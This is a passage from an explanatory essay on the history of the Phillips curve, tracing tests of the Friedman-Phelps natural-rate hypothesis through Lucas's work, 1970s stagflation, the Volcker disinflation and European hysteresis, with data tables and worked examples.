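Suppose also that Friedman and Phelps are right, so α is exactly one, and that unemployment is at its natural rate. The last column shows the inflation a researcher would assume people expected, using a weight of one on last year's inflation.

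| Last year's inflation (%) | Sensible forecast (%) | Actual inflation, on average (%) | Researcher's figure for expected inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Actual inflation rises by half a point for every one-point rise in the researcher's figure, so the researcher reports a coefficient of 0.5 and rejects the theory even though it is true.

The mistake matters once a government acts on it. In the earlier worked example, the natural rate is 5 per cent and each point of unemployment below it adds half a point to inflation. The researcher's equation implies that the government can hold unemployment at 3 per cent permanently with 4 per cent inflation. But if inflation stays at 4 per cent instead of returning to 2 per cent, the old forecasting rule is wrong every year. People start to expect 4 per cent, so inflation rises to 5 per cent and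 keeps rising. Repeating the test with the new data will produce a higher coefficient.

American inflation tended to fade before the late 1960s. In Gordon's 1970 figures, consumer prices rose by 6.5 per cent during 1951 and 1.4 per cent during 1952, and inflation of about 3 per cent in 1957 had halved by 1959. Phillips's British data came from the gold standard era. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) notes that people could expect long-run inflation close to zero under that standard. People who had lived through either period had good reason to treat a year of high inflation as temporary.

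Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, add that people do not forecast from past inflation alone. If a determined opponent of inflation takes over the central bank, people may expect inflation to fall faster than it has before. Sargent used to illustrate this with American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards and often kicks it away on the fourth. If the rules allowed only three attempts, fans would expect the kick on the third, even though teams had almost never kicked then in past games.

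Gordon's use of interest rates did not avoid the difficulty. In *What Do Regressions of Interest on Inflation Show?*, Sargent (1973) found that regressing interest rates on inflation shows how people form expectations only under strict conditions, and may make a short delay look long.

Sargent's argument removed the early evidence against the theory but supplied none in its favour. It also makes the later estimates of a coefficient of one weaker confirmation of the theory. If the equation left out rising costs or some other lasting influence that pushed inflation up year after year, past inflation would have stood in for that influence, and the coefficient on past inflation would have risen too. But unlike the threshold explanation, Sargent's was available before most of the inflation of the 1970s. It also partly answers Gordon's complaint that the theory's believers could choose any rule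 for expectations, because it ties people's forecasts to how inflation has behaved, which researchers can measure separately.

### Lucas's producers and Lucas's countries

Robert Lucas, then at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same criticism of the tests in 1972. In another paper that year, he turned Phelps's islands into a complete mathematical model. Gordon describes its inhabitants as "yeoman farmers" who are both firm and worker. Each sees the price of his own product at once but learns the general price level only later. He should produce more if his product has become more valuable compared with others, but keep his output the same if all prices have risen together.

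He therefore has to guess how much of a surprise in his own price is relative, and past experience gives him the best answer. In a simple version,

share he treats as relative = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

When a farmer's price rises unexpectedly, the share of the rise he treats as relative to other prices is the variance of relative prices divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the general price level. The variance is the average squared size of the surprises. If relative prices typically move by 2 per cent and the general level by 1 per cent, the share is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. A farmer whose price is unexpectedly 5 per cent higher then treats 4 points of the rise as relative and works more. If the general level typically moves by 6 per cent instead, the share is 4 / (4 + 36), or 10 per cent, so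 he treats only half a point as relative and hardly changes his output.

In this model, an unexpected increase in the money supply raises output because producers mistake part of a general price rise for a rise in the relative price of their own goods. This is the best guess they can make with the information they have. The results would show a Phillips curve when plotted, but no government could use it to raise output through steady inflation. Two countries with the same monetary surprises and different average money growth would have the same output but different inflation rates.

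The model implies that the short-run trade-off should be poor where demand is volatile, because producers have learned that most price rises are economy-wide. Lucas tested this in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), using annual data from eighteen countries for 1951 to 1967. He found that the trade-off was less favourable in countries with more volatile demand. Gordon contrasts Argentina, where a burst of spending would mostly raise prices, with the United States, where it would have a larger effect on output. Hall and Sargent also report that high-inflation countries did not have lower unemployment.

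Lucas's data ended in the year of Friedman's address, so evidence for the theory already existed while Solow and Gordon were getting results against it. The evidence came from countries with volatile prices, which the United States lacked. Economists could learn a good deal about persistent inflation from a few such countries, but little from more quarters of American data from the 1950s, however carefully they analysed them. Comparing countries also has a weakness, because Argentina and the United States differed in much besides monetary policy.

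### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Lucas extended the argument about the Phillips curve to the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Economists estimated a model's equations from past data, then calculated the effects of a new policy as if the equations would stay the same. Lucas objected that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do.

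*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a blog post, describes the critique as a more general restatement of the Friedman-Phelps argument. Equations for investment, consumption or anything else that depends on expectations could shift just as the Phillips curve does. The Canadian economist Harry Johnson speculated in 1963 that the Phillips curve might shift if a government tried to hold the economy at one point on it, but he did not develop the idea.

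The critique also applies to the tests' central estimate. *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts*, a study of an economy where wage contracts overlap, finds that the sum of the weights on past wages rises when the central bank is more willing to supply the money that higher wages require. An estimate of 0.45 from years when the central bank resisted inflation is therefore a poor guide to years when it does not.

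Lucas did not show how much any particular equation would change, and a small change could be harmless. Vansteenberghe cites conflicting research on this from the 2000s. One study found that the critique was of modest importance for models of monetary policy, while another found that the usual test could not detect the problem in small samples. The critique gives a reason to doubt a forecast about a new policy, but a better forecast still requires a theory of how people will respond.

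### What rational expectations kept and dropped

Lucas and Sargent both relied on rational expectations, an assumption that John Muth had introduced in 1961. Under this assumption, people still make mistakes, sometimes large ones, but the mistakes average out to zero and have no pattern that people could have spotted with the information they had.

Lucas and Sargent kept the natural rate, the coefficient of one and the idea that only unexpected inflation creates jobs. They dropped the assumption that people learn slowly, so the five-year boom in the earlier worked example would end much sooner.

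Governments lose most of their influence over unemployment when people can predict their policies. If the central bank always speeds up money growth after a year of high unemployment, people learn the rule and raise their inflation forecasts when they see high unemployment, before the extra money arrives. Gordon worked through the algebra in his 1976 survey and found that such a policy has no effect on unemployment, even for a short time. Only unpredictable changes in money growth affect unemployment, and a central bank cannot produce them by following a regular policy.

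Friedman had said that accelerating inflation could keep unemployment below the natural rate. Hall and Sargent point out that this contradicts the broader principle that monetary policy cannot change unemployment in the long run. Hicks had already noted in 1967 that people can expect acceleration too.

The stronger theory did not easily explain how long ordinary recessions last. Governments publish price indexes every month, so producers should discover within weeks whether a price rise is general. Gordon argues that under Lucas's assumptions a boom or slump could therefore last no more than a month, whereas real ones last for years. In his 1976 survey, he attributed the difference to slow price adjustment. If firms change their prices only gradually, even a fall in spending that everyone has foreseen can reduce output and employment. Lucas later said that monetary shocks were not that important.

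Lucas had also assumed that people know from the start how their economy works. In the 1980s other economists asked whether people could learn this by revising their beliefs as new data arrived, and found conditions under which they eventually would. While people are learning, they can be wrong in the same direction for some time, so a government may be able to raise employment temporarily through inflation, as Friedman had supposed.

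## The 1970s: expectations, oil and rising unemployment

Robert Hall had objected to the early tests because the United States had not had inflation for long enough to judge the theory. That changed in the 1970s, when consumer prices rose by an average of 7.1 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent in the 1960s. Average unemployment rose too, from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. Many economists concluded that Friedman and Phelps had been right. However, the decade also brought poor harvests, two large oil price rises, and wage and price controls that the government imposed and then lifted. Any of these could have changed inflation even if expectations had played no part.

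### American figures, 1968–1980

The figures below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column leaves out food and energy, so it roughly shows how far price rises had spread to other goods and services.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Inflation without food and energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
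| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1973 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1976 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 1977 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 1978 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 12.4 |

Inflation and unemployment both rose over the 1970s as a whole, but in this table they rose together in only three years, 1970, 1974 and 1980. In seven of the twelve year-to-year changes they moved in opposite directions, as they would along an ordinary Phillips curve, but the inflation rate that accompanied a given unemployment rate kept rising.

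The years 1969 to 1971 matter most for Friedman and Phelps's prediction because they came before the first oil shock. The Federal Reserve tightened policy in December 1968, and a mild recession followed. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in 1969 to 5.9 per cent in 1971, while inflation edged up and then fell by about a point. Inflation measured by the GDP deflator, a price index covering everything the country produces, did not fall at all. *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (Barsky and Kilian, 2002) puts it at 4.9 per cent a year during the recession and 5.2 per cent over the next three years.

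Whether this fits the theory depends on the natural rate. Gordon reports current estimates of 5.5 to 6 per cent for the mid-1960s. If they are right, unemployment was still below the natural rate in 1970, so inflation should have kept rising that year and levelled off in 1971, which is close to what happened. But economists infer the natural rate largely from the behaviour of inflation, so these estimates are not independent evidence. At the time, many economists used 4 per cent. *Losing the Inflation Anchor* (Reis, 2021) reports that as late as April 1969 Arthur Okun wrote that 4 per cent unemployment was compatible with 2 per cent inflation in the long run. With a natural rate of 4 per cent, inflation should have started falling early in 1970.

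Comparing two years with similar unemployment avoids this problem. Unemployment was 5.7 per cent in 1963 and 5.9 per cent in 1971, but inflation rose from 1.3 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The short-run curve had moved up by about three percentage points before the oil shock of 1973, so oil did not cause the shift.

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon froze wages and prices for ninety days, and looser controls followed. Twelve-month inflation had already fallen from about 6 per cent at the start of 1970 to about 4½ per cent in July 1971, so the recession probably caused some of the slowdown. The controls held down inflation while they lasted, including in 1972, when it was 3.2 per cent. Most of them ended in April 1974, and firms could then raise prices to catch up. Barsky and Kilian note that the official figures therefore understate the rise in inflation in 1973 and overstate it in 1974.

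Food prices rose sharply in 1973 after poor harvests, and between October 1973 and January 1974 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the price of oil roughly fourfold. Inflation reached 11 per cent in 1974, and unemployment reached 8.5 per cent in 1975. By 1976 inflation had fallen by almost half. From 1976 to 1979 unemployment fell and inflation rose again. Oil prices nearly tripled after the Iranian revolution. By 1980 inflation and unemployment were both well above their levels of a decade earlier.

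Britain had a worse decade. According to the Office for National Statistics, retail prices rose by 9.4 per cent in 1971, again before the oil shock, and by 24.2 per cent in 1975. Unemployment rose from 3.7 per cent in 1974 to 5.6 per cent in 1977. In September 1976 the prime minister, James Callaghan, told the Labour Party conference that governments used to think they could spend their way out of a recession, but "that option no longer exists". He said that each attempt since the war had worked only by injecting a bigger dose of inflation, and that higher unemployment had followed. His argument was very close to Friedman's, and Friedman quoted the speech in his Nobel lecture that December.

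### Why economists changed their minds

Most of the shift toward Friedman and Phelps's view came before the oil shock. In early 1969, President Johnson's departing economists wrote that an overheated economy would have higher but not accelerating inflation, while Nixon's incoming advisers accepted Friedman's analysis. Inflation then continued through a recession, and Reis finds that by the end of 1971 this had won the argument for the accelerationists among economists, though not among policy-makers. Regression estimates shifted toward the accelerationist view at about the same time.

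Tobin (1980) described a loose consensus "vintage 1970", built around a Phillips curve that included expected inflation, and reviewed how it had failed to prepare economists and their audiences for the surprises that followed. Even an economist who had accepted everything in Friedman's address by 1972 would have had no reason to forecast 11 per cent inflation in 1974.

The combination of a deep recession and double-digit inflation nevertheless did more than anything else to raise Friedman's reputation. In 1978 Lucas and Sargent cited it when they described the "wreckage" of Keynesian economics. Paul Krugman, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, recalls that his fellow graduate students saw Tobin's 1972 address on the subject as the defense of a losing position, and that everyone knew Friedman had won, "vindicated by stagflation". Palley (2018), who rejects the natural rate,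 says "a series of lucky breaks" helped the profession adopt it.

Lucas gave the clearest statement of the case for Friedman and Phelps in 1981, in a review of a book of lectures by Tobin. He conceded that neither man could have foreseen the inflation of the 1970s. They had predicted that if a decade had high inflation, its average unemployment would be no lower than in a decade of low inflation. The United States then had such a decade, and Lucas called the result "as clear-cut an experimental discrimination as macroeconomics is ever likely to see".

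Inflation averaged nearly five points higher in the 1970s than in the 1960s, but average unemployment was no lower. If the trade-off that Samuelson and Solow drew in 1960 had been permanent, unemployment should have been much lower. The averages therefore support Friedman and Phelps's prediction on the narrow point that higher inflation would not permanently reduce unemployment.

But "clear-cut" is too strong. An experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest steady, while oil prices, food prices, exchange rates and the age of the workforce all changed between these two decades. An economist who thought the coefficient on expected inflation was 0.45 could also have pointed to oil to explain why inflation and unemployment were both high. The comparison rules out a fixed curve, but it is much weaker evidence that the long-run curve is vertical rather than steep.

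### Food, oil and the end of controls

Robert Gordon, who had spent 1970 arguing against the accelerationists, became one of the main authors of the rival explanation. He kept the natural rate and added a term for supply shocks. He calls the result the "triangle" model, because inflation in it depends on inertia, demand and supply. In simplified form,

inflation = weighted average of past inflation − b(u − u*) + z

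The first term represents inertia, and its weights add up to one. The second represents demand, where u* is the natural rate of unemployment. The third, z, represents supply shocks, which include changes in the relative prices of oil and imports, changes in productivity growth, and the effects of imposing and lifting controls. In a year without supply shocks, z is zero and the equation reduces to the accelerationist Phillips curve.

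Gordon interprets the first term differently from Friedman and Phelps. In his view, past inflation affects current inflation partly through expectations and partly because wage contracts last for years and higher costs take time to pass from one firm to the next. Inflation would therefore be slow to change even if people forecast it perfectly.

The numbers from the earlier worked example (a natural rate of 5 per cent, b of 0.5, and people correcting half their error each year) can illustrate the effect of a shock. Suppose everyone expects 2.5 per cent inflation and a rise in oil prices adds 4 percentage points to inflation for one year.

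| Government's choice | Unemployment that year (%) | Inflation that year (%) | Inflation people expect next year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unemployment at the natural rate | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Accept some of each | 7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Keep inflation where it was | 13 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, inflation and unemployment both rise even though unemployment is above the natural rate, which is impossible in the original model. The last column shows that although the shock lasts only a year, inflation stays at 4 or 4.5 per cent if unemployment then stays at 5 per cent, because people have come to expect it. So even if oil caused the inflation of 1974, economists may still need Friedman and Phelps's theory to explain the inflation of 1976.

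Higher oil prices also create unemployment more directly. People cannot easily use less oil, so when its price rises they spend more on it and have less left for other things. Energy's share of American spending tripled between 1972 and 1981. Firms in other industries can keep their staff only if wages fall or the central bank lets total spending grow faster. According to Gordon, wages did not fall in the 1970s and total spending rose by less than was needed, which led to both more inflation and fewer jobs.

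The squeeze shows clearly in growth figures that Barsky and Kilian use to argue something else. From late 1970 to late 1973, total spending in dollars grew by 9.6 per cent a year, with 5.2 per cent inflation and 4.3 per cent real growth. During the recession that followed, spending still grew by 7.8 per cent a year, but inflation was 9.6 per cent, so real output shrank by 1.8 per cent. Higher inflation accounts for 4.3 percentage points of the 6.1-point fall in real growth, and slower growth in spending accounts for the rest. This breakdown doesn't explain why inflation rose.

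In a 1979 book, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder attributed the inflation of 1973–1974 to food prices, oil and the end of controls, and wrote that it was not a "monetary phenomenon". He and Jeremy Rudd repeated the analysis with revised data in a 2008 paper, *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, and concluded that the explanation held up well for both of the decade's inflation spikes. Gordon's model also attributes both peaks to supply shocks.

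Official figures roughly show how much food and energy directly added to inflation. In 1973 inflation rose by 3 points, but by only 0.6 of a point excluding food and energy, so those two items account for about four-fifths of the increase. They directly account for about a third of the 7.8-point rise from 1972 to 1974, and for only about 15 per cent of the rise during the second spike, from 1978 to 1980.

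These shares are minimums because they omit the energy that firms use to make and transport other goods, as well as the effect of ending price controls. Inflation outside food and energy jumped by 4.7 points in 1974, and supply-shock economists attribute much of that to firms raising prices that the government had been holding down. In 1979 and 1980 the consumer price index also counted mortgage interest, so rising interest rates raised measured inflation. Economists mainly disagree about the inflation that remains after these allowances, and about why oil and raw materials became so expensive.

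### Money before oil

Barsky and Kilian argue that excessive money growth came first and caused much of the rise in oil prices. Many commodities with no obvious shortage became more expensive before oil did. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, and by early 1974 it was almost four times its initial level. Lumber and wood pulp prices almost doubled between 1971 and 1974. Unlike a war in the Middle East, a worldwide boom can explain the price of lumber. Barsky and Kilian think that oil prices rose later because most buyers had long-term contracts at fixed prices.

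They trace the boom to the end of Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates in which foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold. Nixon announced the end of this exchange in the same speech as the price freeze. This removed a restraint on the Federal Reserve, which was already expanding the money supply. Foreign central banks tried to stop their currencies from rising against the dollar by creating more of their own money to buy dollars, which spread the expansion abroad. Money growth in ten industrial countries rose sharply in 1971–1972 and again in 1977–1978, each time a year or two before inflation did.

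The recession also had causes that predated the embargo. The Federal Reserve tightened policy in early 1973. Consumers' expectations and the index of leading indicators, which combines statistics that tend to turn before the economy does, peaked that January. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence over 1973 and 1974 came before the oil shock.

Barsky and Kilian built a small model to answer the common objection that money alone cannot raise inflation and lower output at the same time. The model has two kinds of firm. "Sleepy" firms have not noticed that policy has changed, and keep raising prices at last quarter's rate of inflation. "Awake" firms have noticed, and also take account of how far demand exceeds what the economy can produce. Firms wake up gradually, and slightly less than half are awake after two years.

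Suppose money growth rises by 4 percentage points a year at the start of 1971. Prices respond slowly at first, so most of the extra spending raises output, which peaks after about two years. Inflation keeps rising for another year because demand still exceeds capacity and more firms are noticing the change. Once prices are growing faster than the money supply, spending buys less and output falls. For about a year, the economy has rising inflation and shrinking output without any supply shock. The table compares the model with what happened.

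| | Inflation in the model (% a year) | Actual inflation (% a year) | Growth in the model (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1971 to autumn 1973 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Late 1973 to early 1975 | 10.4 | 9.6 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

The model fits well, partly because Barsky and Kilian chose how quickly firms learn about inflation to give it the best chance of matching the timing of the cycle. They also admit that starting the expansion in early 1971 was somewhat arbitrary. The model shows that money could have produced a stagflation of about the right size. This still lends some support to Friedman and Phelps, because the model produces stagflation only through slow learning about inflation.

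Barsky and Kilian's other main argument concerns which prices oil affects. Imported oil enters the consumer price index, but the GDP deflator covers only what the country produces itself, so a one-off rise in import costs need not raise the deflator. Yet the deflator rose strongly in the 1970s, mostly some months after consumer prices. Later swings in the price of oil, such as the collapse of 1986 and the rise of 1999–2000, moved consumer prices but left the deflator nearly unchanged. The two economists take this as a sign that something other than oil was pushing up the deflator in the 1970s.

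Gordon cites research by Blanchard and Riggi that gives other explanations for oil's weaker effect in later decades: a smaller share of oil in the economy, more flexible real wages and more credible central banks. In the 1970s, many workers had contracts that raised their pay automatically with consumer prices, so higher oil prices could raise wages and, through them, the deflator. Barsky and Kilian leave food out of their commodity index and accept that poor harvests raised food prices. Their evidence makes it hard to believe that oil alone explains 1973–1975, but it does not show that the supply shocks were unimportant.

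### Surveys and gold prices

Reis looked at what people at the time expected, rather than inferring it from past inflation as the early tests had done. From 1966 to 1977 the University of Michigan's survey asked households whether prices would go up, down or stay the same, and gave those who answered "up" five ranges to choose from. Reis combined the answers with surveys of professional forecasters and with gold prices from Zurich, where traders could agree on a dollar price for gold to be delivered later.

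The average forecast rose slowly and lagged behind actual inflation, as Friedman and Phelps had assumed. The spread of the answers is more informative. It widened between 1968 and 1971 as some households began to expect much higher inflation while the typical household's forecast changed only a little. Forward prices for gold also rose, although traders may also have doubted that the United States would defend the dollar's official gold price. Reis's combined estimate of expected long-run inflation rises by 2.3 percentage points between 1967 and 1971. The price controls seem to have stopped expectations from rising for a little under two years, but after the oil shock they became completely unanchored.

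Reis's estimate is the best direct evidence for the mechanism in the 1967–68 argument, and it covers the period before oil could have caused the inflation. But he made it half a century later, with statistical methods that nobody had in 1971. Expectations that rise after inflation does could also be a result of inflation without being a cause. However, inflation outside food and energy was higher in 1970 than in 1969, even though demand for labour had fallen in the recession, and rising expectations are the obvious reason.

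The Federal Reserve missed the drift in inflation expectations because it judged them by the yields on long-term bonds. These yields stayed fairly low in the mid-1960s, so William McChesney Martin, its chairman until 1970, concluded that investors still trusted the dollar. When inflation then rose, officials blamed an "inflationary psychology" for which they had no measure.

### What policy-makers were trying to do

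Nelson (2022), in *How Did It Happen?*, examined public statements by American and British officials of the 1970s and found that they wanted low inflation. Textbook accounts often say instead that governments deliberately chose inflation to keep unemployment low, which would make the decade a direct trial of the Phillips curve menu. Nelson argues that the officials' mistake was to think monetary policy had little to do with inflation. They blamed unions, large firms and import costs, and relied on incomes policy, meaning direct restraints on wages and prices. Because they were confident that these restraints would contain inflation, they felt free to let spending grow too fast.

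Nelson's account fits Arthur Burns, who replaced Martin in February 1970 and eased policy at his first meeting. Burns complained that the rules of economics were "not working in quite the way they used to", and he tended to attribute inflation to special factors. Nelson's account also fits Britain, where governments of both parties tried one incomes policy after another.

Other economists give the Phillips curve a larger role. Reis lists belief in a stable curve among the origins of the inflation in the 1960s, along with an unemployment target that was too low, and Barsky and Kilian also mention both. The accounts differ partly because Nelson is writing about the 1970s and deliberately leaves out 1965 to 1969.

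Friedman's conditional prediction applies whether a central bank holds unemployment too low on purpose, because of a bad estimate or through neglect. But Nelson's findings weaken the popular story that governments tried the trade-off, watched it fail and learned that Friedman had been right, because many officials in the 1970s did not believe they were using a trade-off.

### Friedman's Nobel lecture

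A vertical long-run curve means that inflation and unemployment have no lasting relation, but by 1976 higher inflation seemed to go with higher unemployment. Friedman addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment*, by comparing five-year averages for seven industrial countries. Inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions in five of the countries between the late 1950s and early 1960s, but in only one between the late 1960s and early 1970s.

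Friedman divided the history of the subject into three stages. Economists had first accepted a downward-sloping curve, then the natural rate and its vertical long-run curve, and now they had to explain an upward-sloping one. He tentatively suggested that the curve sloped upward because high inflation is usually unsteady. A country whose inflation averages 10 per cent may have 5 per cent one year and 15 the next, as its governments alternate between stimulating the economy and trying to control prices.

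Unsteady inflation could raise unemployment in several ways. Long contracts fixed in money terms become risky, so firms and workers have to renegotiate more often or link payments to a price index, and both are costly. Prices also become worse signals, because firms, like the producers in Lucas's model, struggle to tell whether all prices have risen or only their own. Governments add to the confusion by controlling particular prices. Labour and capital then go to the wrong places, and Friedman thought this very likely raised recorded unemployment.

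In terms of the earlier equations, Friedman was proposing that u* rises when inflation becomes high and erratic. He expected the rise to be temporary, though it might last decades. Once people had adapted their contracts and institutions to the new conditions, the long-run curve would be vertical again.

Friedman's explanation of the upward slope is reasonable, and controls certainly distorted the American economy between 1971 and 1974. But he added it after seeing the data, so the upward slope cannot count as a success for the 1967 theory. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a downward slope can be read as a short-run curve, a vertical one as the natural rate, and an upward one as a transition. Supply shocks explain the same pattern more simply, at least for 1974 and 1980, when inflation and unemployment rose after sudden increases in costs.

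### How much of the decade the argument explains

A rough calculation shows how much of the inflation low unemployment could have caused. If the natural rate was 5.75 per cent, the middle of the range Gordon reports, unemployment from 1966 to 1970 was below it by a total of about 9 points, summed over the five years. Inflation rose from 1.6 per cent in 1965 to 5.7 per cent in 1970. Each year at one point below the natural rate therefore added just under half a point to inflation, a plausible amount.

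From 1972 to 1979 unemployment averaged 6.4 per cent, above the assumed natural rate. If unemployment had the same effect on inflation, inflation should have fallen by about 2½ percentage points between 1971 and 1979, but it rose by almost 7. Low unemployment could explain the whole rise only if the natural rate had been more than 8 per cent, a level that actual unemployment exceeded only in 1975.

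The rise in inflation up to 1971 is thus the part of the record that fits Friedman and Phelps's prediction. After years of very low unemployment, inflation kept rising, expected inflation rose with it, and inflation stayed above its 1963 level even when unemployment returned to its level of that year. Both men had described this sequence in print before most of it happened. Their argument also explains why higher inflation did not bring lower unemployment over the decade as a whole.

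Friedman and Phelps's argument does not account for the two spikes. Nothing in the papers of 1967 and 1968 would have led a reader to expect inflation to more than triple between 1972 and 1974 with unemployment at about 5 per cent, or the deepest recession since the war to begin while inflation was still rising. Explaining those events requires food and oil prices and the end of price controls, or a monetary expansion much larger than the unemployment figures alone would suggest, and probably both. Yet in 1976, when oil prices were no longer jumping and unemployment was 7.7 per cent, prices outside food and energy were still rising at 6.5 per cent a year. Inflation would have persisted in this way if people had come to expect it, although Gordon's slow-moving contracts would have had much the same effect.

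## How the theory's other predictions fared from 1979 to 2026

By the late 1970s, American workers and firms had lived with high inflation long enough to expect it to continue. According to Friedman and Phelps's theory, a central bank could still end high inflation, but unemployment would have to stay above the natural rate for some years, until people expected lower inflation. Unemployment would then fall back to the natural rate. If the Phillips curve were permanent, unemployment would have to stay high for as long as inflation stayed low.

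### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and tightened policy until short-term interest rates reached about 19 per cent in 1981. The United States had two recessions in three years. The figures are from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 1981 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 1982 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
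| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 1985 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 1986 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 1987 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 1988 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Unemployment was slightly lower in 1988 than in 1979, when it was 5.8 per cent, but inflation had fallen from 11.3 per cent to 4.1. Cheaper oil accounts for part of the fall, though inflation excluding food and energy also fell by more than half. Reducing inflation caused severe unemployment, at 7 per cent or more for seven years, but this was temporary, as the theory predicted.

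Economists usually explained the speed of the fall in inflation by a steep Phillips curve. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one such calculation by James Stock and Mark Watson, in which each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate lowered inflation by 0.67 of a percentage point a year between 1960 and 1983. Hazell and his co-authors think this greatly overstates the effect of unemployment, because people's beliefs about the central bank were changing at the same time.

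Their reasoning starts with a firm that sets a price today and keeps it for some months. The firm cares about inflation over those months, so inflation now depends on the inflation people expect next. That depends in turn on what they expect after it, and so on into the distant future. Leaving out temporary shocks, the chain leads to

inflation = expected long-run inflation − ψ × (unemployment − its expected long-run level)

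where ψ is the effect of a point of unemployment. Suppose people come to believe that the central bank will deliver 4 per cent inflation in the long run instead of 8. Inflation then falls by four points even if unemployment does not change. If unemployment happens to be rising too, a researcher who overlooks the change in belief will give unemployment the credit for the whole fall.

Comparing states avoids this mistake. Nakamura (2022), a co-author, gives the example of a recession that hits Texas but not Illinois. The two states share a central bank, so a change in beliefs about long-run inflation affects both and cancels out of the difference between them. The team built new price indexes for each state going back to 1978 and focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because firms often set the prices of other goods nationally.

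Hazell and colleagues find that unemployment had only a small effect on inflation even in the early 1980s, and that the curve has since become about half as steep. Without the correction for national changes, their estimate of the curve before 1990 is 50 to 100 times steeper. Forecasters' long-run inflation expectations fell by about 4 percentage points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in inflation outside food and energy.

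This is good evidence for the central idea of 1967, that expected inflation passes fully into actual inflation, though applying a slope measured across states to the whole country requires a model of how the states' economies interact. It fits adaptive expectations less well, because people revised their forecasts based on what they thought the new chairman would do, as well as when inflation came in below what they had forecast.

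Even so, Volcker may have needed the recession to lower inflation. Hazell and his co-authors suggest that the public came to believe he was serious partly because he let unemployment rise so far and kept his job. If so, unemployment lowered inflation largely by changing what people believed about policy.

### European unemployment and hysteresis

European governments also brought inflation down in the 1980s, but there the unemployment stayed. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, give these unemployment rates, in per cent:

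| | United States | United Kingdom | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1976–1980 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 1982 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 1984 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

British inflation rose from 4.4 per cent in 1984 to 5.5 per cent in 1985, even though unemployment was 12 per cent. If the natural rate had still been 2 or 3 per cent, inflation should have fallen quickly. Economists estimated that the unemployment rate at which inflation would hold steady had risen almost as much as unemployment itself. In one set of estimates, it rose in Britain from 2.4 per cent in the late 1960s to 9.2 per cent in the early 1980s, and in West Germany from 1.3 to 6.2 per cent.

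Friedman had always said that the natural rate could change, but only for real, non-monetary reasons such as union power or minimum wages. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers looked for such causes in Britain and found few large enough to explain the rise in unemployment. Unemployment benefits replaced 51 per cent of earnings in 1970 and 54 per cent in 1982. An index of the mismatch between unemployed workers and vacant jobs hardly changed. Productivity growth had slowed and employment taxes had risen, which would make workers too expensive at their old wages, but wages should eventually have adjusted.

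They concluded that the slump itself had raised the natural rate, an effect called hysteresis. Their main explanation was that unions bargain for the workers who still have jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, whose union asks for the highest wage that keeps them all employed. If a recession cuts the workforce to 90, the union then represents only those 90 and asks for the highest wage that keeps them employed. At that wage, the firm has no reason to rehire the other ten, so employment stays at 90 until something else changes it.

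Blanchard later thought this argument too strong. Workers who still have jobs know they could lose them, so high unemployment makes them more cautious, and firms can threaten to hire from outside. His review fifty years after the address, *Should We Get Rid of the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (Blanchard 2017), separated the claim that monetary policy cannot change the natural rate from the claim that unemployment below that rate makes inflation keep rising. Either claim can fail without the other.

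To test the first claim, he needed recessions that monetary policy had clearly caused. Among 122 recessions in 22 advanced economies over half a century, he found 22 that followed a deliberate attempt to lower inflation. He compared average unemployment several years before each recession with the average several years after. Unemployment was 1 to 3 percentage points higher afterwards, depending on the years he chose. Inflation was fairly steady by then, which suggests that the natural rate had risen with unemployment.

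Blanchard points out weaknesses in the test. Most of the 22 recessions happened in the early 1980s, so something else that affected many countries then could explain the result. Unemployment ended up higher in only 15 to 19 of the 22. Output fell below its earlier trend in just 55 per cent of the comparisons, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

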